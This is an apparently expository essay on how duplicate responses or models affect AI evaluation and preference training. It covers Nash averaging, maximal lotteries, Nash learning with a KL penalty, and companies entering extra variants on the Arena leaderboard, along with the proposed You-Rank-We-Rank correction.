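The paper's example has three agents in a cycle, A, B and C, each of which beats the next 99% of the time, for log-odds of 4.6. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and every rating is 0. After a copy of C is added, C and its copy get a sixth each, and all the ratings stay at 0. A plain average of the log-odds would instead lower A to −1.15 and raise B to 1.15, because A loses to C, B beats C, and C is now counted twice.

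When there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues state a theorem that the ratings are then invariant to redundant copies, but this isn't always true. Suppose A and B are exactly tied with each other and both beat C and D. C's log-odds are −2 against A and −1 against B, and D's are −1.2 and −2. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each half the weight, so C is rated −1.5 and D −1.6. Adding a copy of A changes the most even mixture to a third each on A, its copy and B. C then falls to −1.67 and D rises to −1.47, which puts D above C. Exact ties are rare in measured win rates, so this gap in the theorem is not much of a practical worry.

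Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the idea to 20 agents and 54 Atari games. One player picks an agent and the other picks a game on which agents score badly, so duplicating an agent or a game doesn't change the result. Humans tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had only seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

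The tie is weak evidence for that reading, because every agent with positive probability in an equilibrium has the same rating. The equilibrium also concentrates on games that are hard for the agents being evaluated. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user. Someone who considers a skill important can't give it more weight by including more tests of it.

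In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Marc Lanctot and colleagues treat agents as candidates and tasks as voters. They recommend maximal lotteries, a voting method, for their consistency properties, including resistance to clones. Under this method, copying an agent has no effect, but copying a task adds a voter and can change the result.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended clone invariance to games with any number of players, including games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Such games can have many unrelated Nash equilibria, which are also hard to compute, so the paper used coarse correlated equilibria instead. These are joint distributions over all players' choices from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy in advance.

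A strategy's deviation rating is the amount a player would gain by switching to it, so the best possible rating is 0. The algorithm finds the distribution that minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach it, and repeats for the rest. An exact copy of a strategy duplicates a constraint and adds ways to divide the same probability, but it makes no new set of gains possible, so the ratings stay the same, even with ties. In the example with A, B, C and D, both C and D get −1.56 with or without a copy of A.

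Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 language-model tasks. Two players each pick a model and compete on the difference in their scores. A third picks the task and receives the size of that difference, which favours tasks that separate the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, each strong on a different task, such as writing code or summarising. Elo ratings were nearly identical to plain averages, and neither method produced this tie. The tie fairly describes models with different strengths, but it doesn't much help someone choose between them.

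### Training a language model on the game

A language model is a lottery over responses, so it can serve as a strategy in the game. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. They then trained the language model towards the equilibrium, where no other model's responses would be preferred to its own more than half the time.

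Duplicates in the training data can change a reward model's scores, because each score depends on the other responses in the data. A preference model estimates the win rate for one pair, and that target doesn't depend on which other pairs are in the dataset. Munos and colleagues concede that with limited data or an imperfect network, the mix of responses still affects which pairs the model predicts accurately.

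In their example, three types of people each care about one pair of responses and are indifferent about the rest. Type 1 prefers *y*₂ to *y*₁, type 2 prefers *y*₁ to *y*₃, and type 3 prefers *y*₃ to *y*₂. If type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, *y*₁ gets the highest reward, and training without a KL penalty produces only *y*₁. If type 1 is slightly more common, training produces only *y*₂. The equilibrium hardly changes between these cases. With 30.3% of people in type 1 and the rest split evenly, it gives *y*₁ and *y*₂ probabilities of about 34.8% each and *y*₃ 30.3%.

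Munos and colleagues tested their algorithm, Nash-MD, on text summarisation, with a large Google model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play beat the RLHF model in 48.9%, and a model trained against the fixed starting model beat it in 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment shows how to implement the method and doesn't establish that it is better than RLHF. They didn't test it with added duplicates.

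Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution of the Nash-learning objective without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. They then trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population.

In one population, two fifths of people rank red, green, blue, and three fifths rank blue, red, green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present green as an irrelevant alternative, but it is also a clone, because everyone ranks it directly below red. These are in fact the five ballots from the earlier Borda example, in which a decoy let B overtake A. The results were as the theory predicts:

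| Population | RLHF | Lottery-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Green added below red | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Majority cycle of three colours | Green, always | About 33% each |

This experiment demonstrates the aggregation rule cleanly but doesn't test paraphrases. The answers were single words, and the lottery-based training looked up each win rate in the dataset instead of predicting it. To help this training, the researchers also drew 10% of each batch evenly from the three colours.

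Nash learning has an advantage unrelated to clones. A method can't identify the response with the highest mean reward from comparisons, but it can limit how far its choice falls short. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and others, which assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an annotator's chance of choosing the better response is the logistic function of η times the reward gap. For large η, the best achievable mean reward is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves. No method that uses one comparison per annotator has a better worst case. For a standard reward model followed by unrestricted optimisation, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

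### A slightly better copy

Exact clones do not change maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that an approximate clone can, however close it is to the original.

To see how, add a copy *c*′ that has the same win rates as *c* against *a* and *b* but beats *c* itself 50.1% of the time. Any probability on *c* would now do better on *c*′, so the lottery moves all of it:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *c*′ |
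|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.425 | 0.151 | 0.425 | |
| Exact copy | 0.425 | 0.151 | 0.425 shared | 0.425 shared |
| Copy beats *c* 50.1% of the time | 0.425 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Copy also does one point better against *a* and *b* | 0.394 | 0.181 | 0 | 0.425 |

The probability of *c* falls from 0.425 to zero, and the fall would be just as large if *c*′ won 50.0001% of the time. Maximal lotteries therefore fail any definition that requires every original alternative to keep roughly the same probability.

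But a reader of the responses would hardly notice, because *c*′ says nearly the same thing as *c* and appears as often as *c* used to. If the original lottery is unique, the jump always stays inside the group as the copy approaches its original. The copy's margins approach those of an exact duplicate, so the merged lottery must approach the only maximal lottery on the old alternatives, and the outsiders' probabilities approach their old values. For a distribution over texts, it would make sense to measure both how much probability moves and how far it moves in the embedding space. By that measure, shifting 0.425 to a neighbouring point is a small change.

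The jump can affect alternatives that weren't copied if the original contest is close. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the lottery gives A probability 1. If B′, a slightly improved B, joins them and beats both 50.1% of the time, the lottery gives B′ probability 1 and A probability 0. A copy close enough to B would still lose to A and couldn't cause this. But how close it must be depends on A's lead, which can be arbitrarily small, so no single distance is safe for every dataset. Under the weighted loss, adding B′ would hardly change the scores.

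Balduzzi and colleagues had already encountered this discontinuity in 2018. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the win rates moves the equilibrium from an even split between two agents to a single agent, and a third agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5. They mention that smoother approximations to the equilibrium exist but aren't invariant to copies.

The KL penalty in Nash learning produces just such a smoother equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that it is unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who favour better options without always choosing the best. If μ is the starting model and τ the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium π satisfies

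$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big)$$

where *P*(*y* ≻ π) is the chance that *y* is preferred to a response drawn from π. With τ = 0.01, and with *c* and *c*′ sharing what was *c*'s third of the starting probability, the copy that wins 50.1% of the time ends up only about 4% more likely than *c*.

In this equation, an exact copy has the same *P*(*y* ≻ π) as its original, so only their total starting probability matters. If the copy takes its starting probability from the original, nothing changes for the other alternatives. If it adds probability, as it does when every alternative starts with an equal share, the two together gain probability at the others' expense. This is why smoothing loses the invariance in Balduzzi and colleagues' setting but can keep it for a language model.

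Near-copies are then harmless too. The following bound doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose the copy's win rates all lie within *d* of those an exact copy would have, and let *T* be the largest amount by which the probability of any set of responses differs between the two equilibria. Take logarithms of both equilibrium equations, subtract one from the other, and average using the difference between the distributions as weights. The game's own payoffs cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The left side becomes the sum of two KL divergences, which is at least 4*T*², and the right side is at most 2*Td*/τ. Hence

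$$T \le \frac{d}{2\tau}$$

With a penalty, then, the jump disappears, though a weak penalty makes the bound loose.

### Win rates or distances

The weighted loss and the equilibrium methods differ mainly in how they recognise a copy:

| | Weighted loss | Maximal lottery | Nash learning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | No score changes | Others keep their probabilities if the lottery is unique | Others keep theirs if the copy only shares the original's starting probability |
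| Near-copy | Scores change slightly | Probability can jump within the group, or beyond it in a close race | Probabilities change slightly, on the same condition |
| Distance needed | Yes, and a reference space | No | No, but a starting model |
| Output | A score for every alternative | A distribution, often with many zeros | A distribution |

The maximal lottery avoids a weakness of uniqueness weights because it uses win rates instead of distances between answers. If annotators judge the letter, list and dialogue versions of *c*'s answer exactly as they judge *c*, the maximal lottery treats them as copies despite the distances between them, and gives *a* and *b* the same probabilities as before. It also distinguishes two sentences with opposite meanings, however close their embeddings are, because annotators will judge them differently.

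The lottery can also make the opposite mistake and treat two unrelated answers as versions of the same one. This happens when they have the same win rates against every other answer and each beats the other half the time, even if each has its own supporters. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point about Nash averaging, which can't distinguish tasks whose differences don't affect the agents' scores.

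The lottery also requires a win rate for every pair, which takes many comparisons. In the Paris experiment, each description appeared in only one. A preference model can estimate the missing win rates, but only from similarities between texts. This reintroduces something like a distance, but one that is learned from data and harder to inspect.

A developer who wants to rank, filter or monitor responses needs scores, because a lottery that gives probability 1 to one alternative doesn't rank the rest. If the aim is to train a language model that reflects a divided population, a lottery is closer to the final model. Scores still have to go through another step, and duplicates can affect that step too.

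### From stable scores to a trained model

With a KL penalty, the best response distribution for a given reward is proportional to the starting distribution times *e* to the power β*r*(*y*). Suppose *a* and *b* have equal rewards, and a perfectly clone-robust method gives *b*′, a copy of *b*, the same reward as well. The exponential is then the same for all three, and the trained model simply reproduces its starting probabilities:

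| Start | *a* | *b* and *b*′ together |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* equally likely, no copy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| *b*′ takes half of *b*'s probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, *b*'s answer has gained a sixth of the total probability although no reward has changed. More generally, if *k* versions of an answer each start with the same probability as a rival, the effect is the same as raising the answer's reward by ln(*k*)/β. With β = 10, having ten versions is equivalent to raising the reward by about 0.23, which is more than the gap of about 0.17 between *a* and *c* in the three-type population under the weighted loss. If *a* and *c* start with equal probability, *a* becomes about 5.5 times as likely as *c*, so six versions of *c* would together be more likely than *a*.

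This calculation applies to a system that chooses from a fixed list of responses and initially gives each the same probability. One remedy would be to use the uniqueness weights as the starting probabilities, since adding a near-copy to a group hardly changes the group's total weight. The output would then depend on the reference space a second time.

A language model is usually closer to the third row. It already divides its probability among all the wordings of an answer, and adding another wording to the preference dataset doesn't change the starting model. If the wordings have equal rewards, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the answer's total share depends on its total starting probability, not on how many wordings the dataset contains. But if developers also trained the starting model on the duplicated responses, that answer could become more likely before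 any reward is applied.

Near-copies have slightly different rewards, and a large β magnifies the difference. The bound from the direct proof allows two responses 0.01 apart to differ in score by 0.05 when *K* = 2 and λ = 0.1. At β = 10, the ratio of final to starting probability could then be 1.65 times as large for one response as for the other. A developer who wants stable behaviour therefore needs score changes to be small compared with 1/β, which is stricter than requiring a stable ranking.

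Even then, the starting probabilities affect the result. If the starting model gives *b*'s answer 90% of its probability and *a*'s answer 10%, equal rewards leave them at 90% and 10%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship, a voting rule that draws one person at random and adopts that person's favourite. In the pretrained model's case, people who have written more text are more likely to be drawn. On that view, the KL penalty preserves part of an earlier vote in which the number of copies affected the result.

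## 2025 and 2026: duplicate models on public leaderboards

The same statistics can rank whole language models instead of single responses. The best-known public ranking of this kind is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A high rank has commercial value, and so does the ranking itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. An obvious way for a company to try to raise its model's rank is to enter the model again.

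### From votes to ranks

Arena began with Elo ratings and now fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. It still uses the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Arena gives each model a unique rank and adds a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

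A model's rank spread can be wide because the leading models have similar scores. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the text leaderboard for 12–18 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 points and the tenth model had 1494, a gap that corresponds to the leader winning 54% of votes between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507 ± 8, but its rank spread ran from second to at least ninth. Claude Opus 4.6 (third and seventh) and Claude Opus 4.7 (fifth and tenth) each appeared twice in the top ten, at different reasoning settings.

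Arena shows some models more often than others. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's rules, the fit reweights the votes so that the sampling rates don't bias the scores. This corrects for how often a model appears in battles but not for how many similar models are on the list, so it differs from the reweighting that Procaccia and colleagues proposed. If Arena's reweighting makes every pair of models count equally, the fitted scores rank models by their average win rate against the listed models, and a model listed at two settings counts as two opponents.

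### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million Arena battles and 243 models. They found that Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the result they liked. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.)

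The paper's simulation doesn't establish how much picking the best result helps. Its text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators correctly objected that the simulation draws the variants from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that the spread determines the gain.

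The experiments on the real site are more informative. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores show only statistical noise because their intervals overlap. The intervals do overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. The gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. LMArena also says that it is good to help companies find their best model, which is a fair defense only of the part of a gap that isn't due to luck.

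Extra variants also bring in data, since companies see the prompts that users send to their models. With three variants instead of one, Singh and colleagues collected 19.4% of prompts instead of 5.9%. They then fine-tuned a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

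### What luck is worth

A short calculation gives the size of the lucky part. Suppose a company enters *N* identical models, and each score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. The best of the *N* scores then exceeds the true score by an average of

$$\text{SE} \times \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} N\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where SE is the standard error of one score, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. On the October 2026 leaderboard, models with between 4,000 and 5,000 votes had intervals of about ±9 points, which suggests a standard error of a little under 5. Taking it as 5 gives:

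| Identical entries | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees well with the last row. It calls this boost minimal. The boost is minimal compared with the 100 points in the simulation, but 11 more points would have moved the tenth model on the October list up to third.

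The excess shrinks as new votes come in, because the luck in the test votes doesn't carry over to them. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 11 points falls to about 6.6. With 27,000 new votes, it falls to 1.1. Discarding the test votes would remove the excess immediately, but the score would be noisier in the first weeks.

### The present rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena's current rules include neither measure. Companies may test several variants before a release, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results with them privately. If a company then releases a model it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena has used this label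 since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The rules are stricter about which model gets the score. In April 2025, Meta's entry turned out to be a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). To get a score at launch through early access on Arena, a company must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or withhold the score, so companies can discard unlucky results only from private tests.

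### Opponents and luck

Adding a copy of a model to a leaderboard can change the ranking in two ways. One is the problem from reward learning, in which the copy changes the mix of opponents the other models face. This problem arises only when voters disagree, and even unlimited votes don't remove it.

A single copy has little effect of this kind on a crowded leaderboard. In the three-type population, *b* does 19 percentage points better than *a* against *c*. If voters on a leaderboard with 300 models disagreed as sharply, one extra copy of *c* would move *b*'s average win rate relative to *a*'s by about 0.06 percentage points, or less than half a point on Arena's scale. Forty copies would produce a shift of roughly 15 points.

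The other way duplicates can help a company is through luck, even if all voters agree and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. This advantage disappears with unlimited votes, but until then a single extra entry raises the company's best score by more than half a standard error on average.

Uniqueness weights correct for the mix of opponents, but not for random variation in the votes. If a company enters ten identical models and the weighted loss counts them as a single opponent, each still gets a score based on its own votes, so the highest of the ten scores is still about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. The robustness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes exact win rates. The clone-invariant ratings from game theory make the same assumption, and noisy win rates make identical models look different.

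Pooling the votes of all ten models would solve the problem, since the company would then have one score with a smaller error, but Arena would have to know which models are identical.

### When a copy pays

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of luck in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that every voter follows the same Bradley–Terry model, the most favourable case for Arena's method, and that each pair of models gets *s* votes. Each producer has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter, and the platform can't tell which entries are copies.

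Producers in this model care only about coming first, but they can do so on many lists, such as all models, open-weight models, or models below a certain price. Each producer assigns every list an importance, with the importances adding up to 1, and earns a list's importance by topping it. This explains why a company would enter a model that can't win overall. For example, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 were clearly weaker than its closed ones at the time.

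A copy affects its producer's chances in two ways. The extra draw of votes, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect, always helps. The "new competitor" effect is the change in all the models' fitted scores once voters have compared the copy with the existing models. It can help or hurt, but it is small when there are many models and many votes.

They prove that one more copy raises the producer's expected payoff if the following conditions hold on a group of lists that matters to the producer:

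- The model has at least some fixed chance of coming first.
- There is at least some fixed chance that none of the producer's models comes first.
- The numbers of models and of votes per pair are large enough for those chances and for the importance of the lists.

Copying a model doesn't help if it has no chance of winning or is already certain to win. More votes make the winner more predictable, so the theorem matters mainly in close races. In the closest possible race, *n* producers each have one equally good model and win with probability 1/*n*. If one producer enters *k* copies instead, that producer wins with probability *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). With ten producers, entering ten copies raises the chance from 10% to 53%.

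One step in the proof incorrectly puts the chance that the original and the copy both beat every rival at no more than the product of their separate chances. Suppose there is one rival and all three entries are equally good. The original and the copy each beat the rival half the time, so the product is 1/4. But the rival comes last a third of the time, so the chance that both beat it is 1/3. This is higher than the product because bad luck for the rival helps both entries. In this example, the copy still raises the producer's chance of first place from 1/2 to 2/3. The theorem probably holds with a smaller gain, since a copy with its own votes will sometimes win when the original doesn't.

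### Copies in simulated arenas

To estimate the size of the effect, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores. They added between one and five copies of a model, simulated the votes, and recorded the best rank any of the copies reached. They repeated this for each model on several leaderboards.

Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The largest average gains, around eight places, were on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. Each additional copy added to the gain, but by slightly less than the one before.

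The models that gained most were in the middle of the ranking, where many scores are close together and a few points move a model several places. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, so the headline number overstates the benefit to a company hoping to take first place. In the simulations, every pair also gets the same number of votes and all voters have the same tastes, so the results don't include the opponent effect that arises when voters disagree.

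### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a mechanism that needs no information about which models are copies. Its only added requirement is that each producer rank its own models.

Suppose producer P enters a model X, a copy X′ and a weaker model W. Producers Q and R enter Y and Z.

1. P submits its ranking, which is X, then X′, then W. It has to do this without knowing how the votes will turn out.
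2. The platform collects votes and fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual.
3. The platform lowers each model's score to the lowest score among that model and all the models its producer ranked above it.
4. The platform ranks everyone by the corrected scores. If two models from one producer tie, the producer's ranking decides.

| Model | Producer | True score | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
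| X | P | 1500 | 1494 | 1494 |
| X′ | P | 1500 | 1511 | 1494 |
| W | P | 1480 | 1498 | 1494 |
| Y | Q | 1503 | 1505 | 1505 |
| Z | R | 1490 | 1496 | 1496 |

The order by fitted score is X′, Y, W, Z, X, and P wins because one of its two identical models was lucky. The order by corrected score is Y, Z, X, X′, W. X′ doesn't benefit from its luck here because P put X above it.

P would have won by ranking X′ above X, but it could not have known which copy would get the luckier score. The copy that P ranks higher has the same score distribution as a single entry, and the lower copy can never overtake it, so adding a second copy does not give P another chance to win by luck.

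It matters that the platform takes the minimum, because averaging would still reward submitting a copy. ICML, a machine-learning conference, has tried a related idea from Weijie Su for peer review, in which authors rank their own papers. When the review scores contradict the authors' ranking, Su's method in effect averages the scores. If the platform did the same, X would keep its higher score in the half of cases where it scored above X′, and would otherwise get the average of the two. Its expected score would then be about 0.28 standard errors above the true one, half the gain from an extra copy under Arena's method.

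### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that You-Rank-We-Rank is approximately clone-robust. For every ε > 0, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, no producer can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by submitting anything other than one copy of each of its distinct models. This holds for any rankings the producers submit, including dishonest or ill-informed ones.

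The theorem assumes, as before, that one Bradley–Terry model describes all voters, that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that the gap in quality between any two models has a fixed limit. It also assumes that each producer has a bounded number of models and that all producers enter at the same time.

"Enough votes" may be a very large number. The guarantee depends on the new-competitor effect being small, and Hays and colleagues bound the change in any model's chance of winning by

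$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where *m* is the number of models and *C* is a constant. They summarise the possible gain as being of order 1/√*s*, but more votes don't reduce the first term. In the second, their proof lets *C<sub>m</sub>* grow in proportion to *m*<sup>3/4</sup>. With 300 models and 30 votes per pair, *m*<sup>3/4</sup>/√*s* is about 13, while a probability can't change by more than 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 520,000 votes per pair. The unknown constant in front could improve these figures or make them worse. Because *C<sub>m</sub>* grows, the proof also supports a slightly weaker theorem than the one stated, in which the number of votes required depends on the number of models.

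The simulations are better evidence that the mechanism works at a realistic size. When producers submitted correct rankings under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain from copying was close to zero on every leaderboard, even with five copies. A few models still gained about two places through the new-competitor effect.

The mechanism doesn't correct for disagreement among voters, which Hays and colleagues leave to the earlier work on clones. For example, it wouldn't undo the reversal that a duplicate of *c* causes in the three-type population. If the three alternatives belong to different producers and the win rates are exact, *c* and its duplicate have equal scores, so the mechanism has nothing to correct. A platform worried about both problems could in principle fit the weighted loss and then apply the correction, though nobody has tested the combination.

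### When producers rank their models wrongly

If every producer ranks its models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In that case, a model's true score is the lowest true score in its group, and the minimum of several numbers that are each off by at most 10 points is also off by at most 10 points. In the example, the largest error falls from 18 points to 14, and the number of pairs in the wrong order falls from four to two.

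The guarantee covers only the largest error, and the correction always lowers scores. If a producer has ten distinct but equally good models, the last in its ranking gets the minimum of ten noisy scores. That minimum is 1.54 standard errors too low on average, so a company with many similar models could reasonably object.

When the producers' rankings were correct, the simulated leaderboards came closer to the true order in all six arenas, often by many tens of swaps between neighbouring models. Hays and colleagues then added random errors to the producers' rankings, ranging from about 30 to 400 swaps on a leaderboard of about 300 models. You-Rank-We-Rank remained more accurate than the ordinary fit in most settings, and lost its advantage only when there were about as many swaps as models.

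Random errors are a fairly gentle test, because a producer may misrank its models on purpose. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of topping a list. If the producer honestly ranked the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would drag the open-weight model down, so it ranks the open-weight model first instead.

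Hays and colleagues offer two variants of the mechanism:

- **Correction within each list.** The platform compares a model only with its producer's other models on the same list. Honest ranking is then optimal with any number of votes, provided that the producer has entered one copy of each model. The drawback is that two models can appear in one order on one list and in the opposite order on another.
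- **Correction only for close scores.** The platform applies a producer's ranking only to models with overlapping confidence intervals. Plain You-Rank-We-Rank can stay wrong forever if a producer puts its worst model first, because all its other models get a score no higher than that one's. In this variant, the votes eventually overrule the producer.

Producers could also use private testing to find out how their models compare. Hays and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the public score uses only fresh votes.

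### Second names and late entries

The correction applies only among models from the same producer, so the platform has to know who produced each model. If ten producers each have one equally good model on the leaderboard and one of them adds a copy under the name of a subsidiary or partner, its chance of coming first rises from 10% to 2/11, or 18%, the same as without the correction. Hays and colleagues don't analyse this case.

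The same model can appear under separate names without any deception. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 hosted by the company fal.ai separately from the one ByteDance served itself, because of differences in hosting. Arena's current rules admit only "first-party foundation models", a restriction that doesn't appear in the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The current rules also require each model to be available to the public and to stay available for at least 30 days. These rules make it harder to enter a model under a false name, but a company with several genuine subsidiaries could still meet them.

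Timing is a harder problem because companies add models to real leaderboards throughout the year. Hays and colleagues describe an attack in which a producer enters a copy, sees its score, and then enters another copy that it ranks above the first. The producer can repeat this until a copy gets a high score by luck. The platform could prevent this by forbidding producers to rank a new model above an old one, but then a new model could never score higher than the one it replaced.
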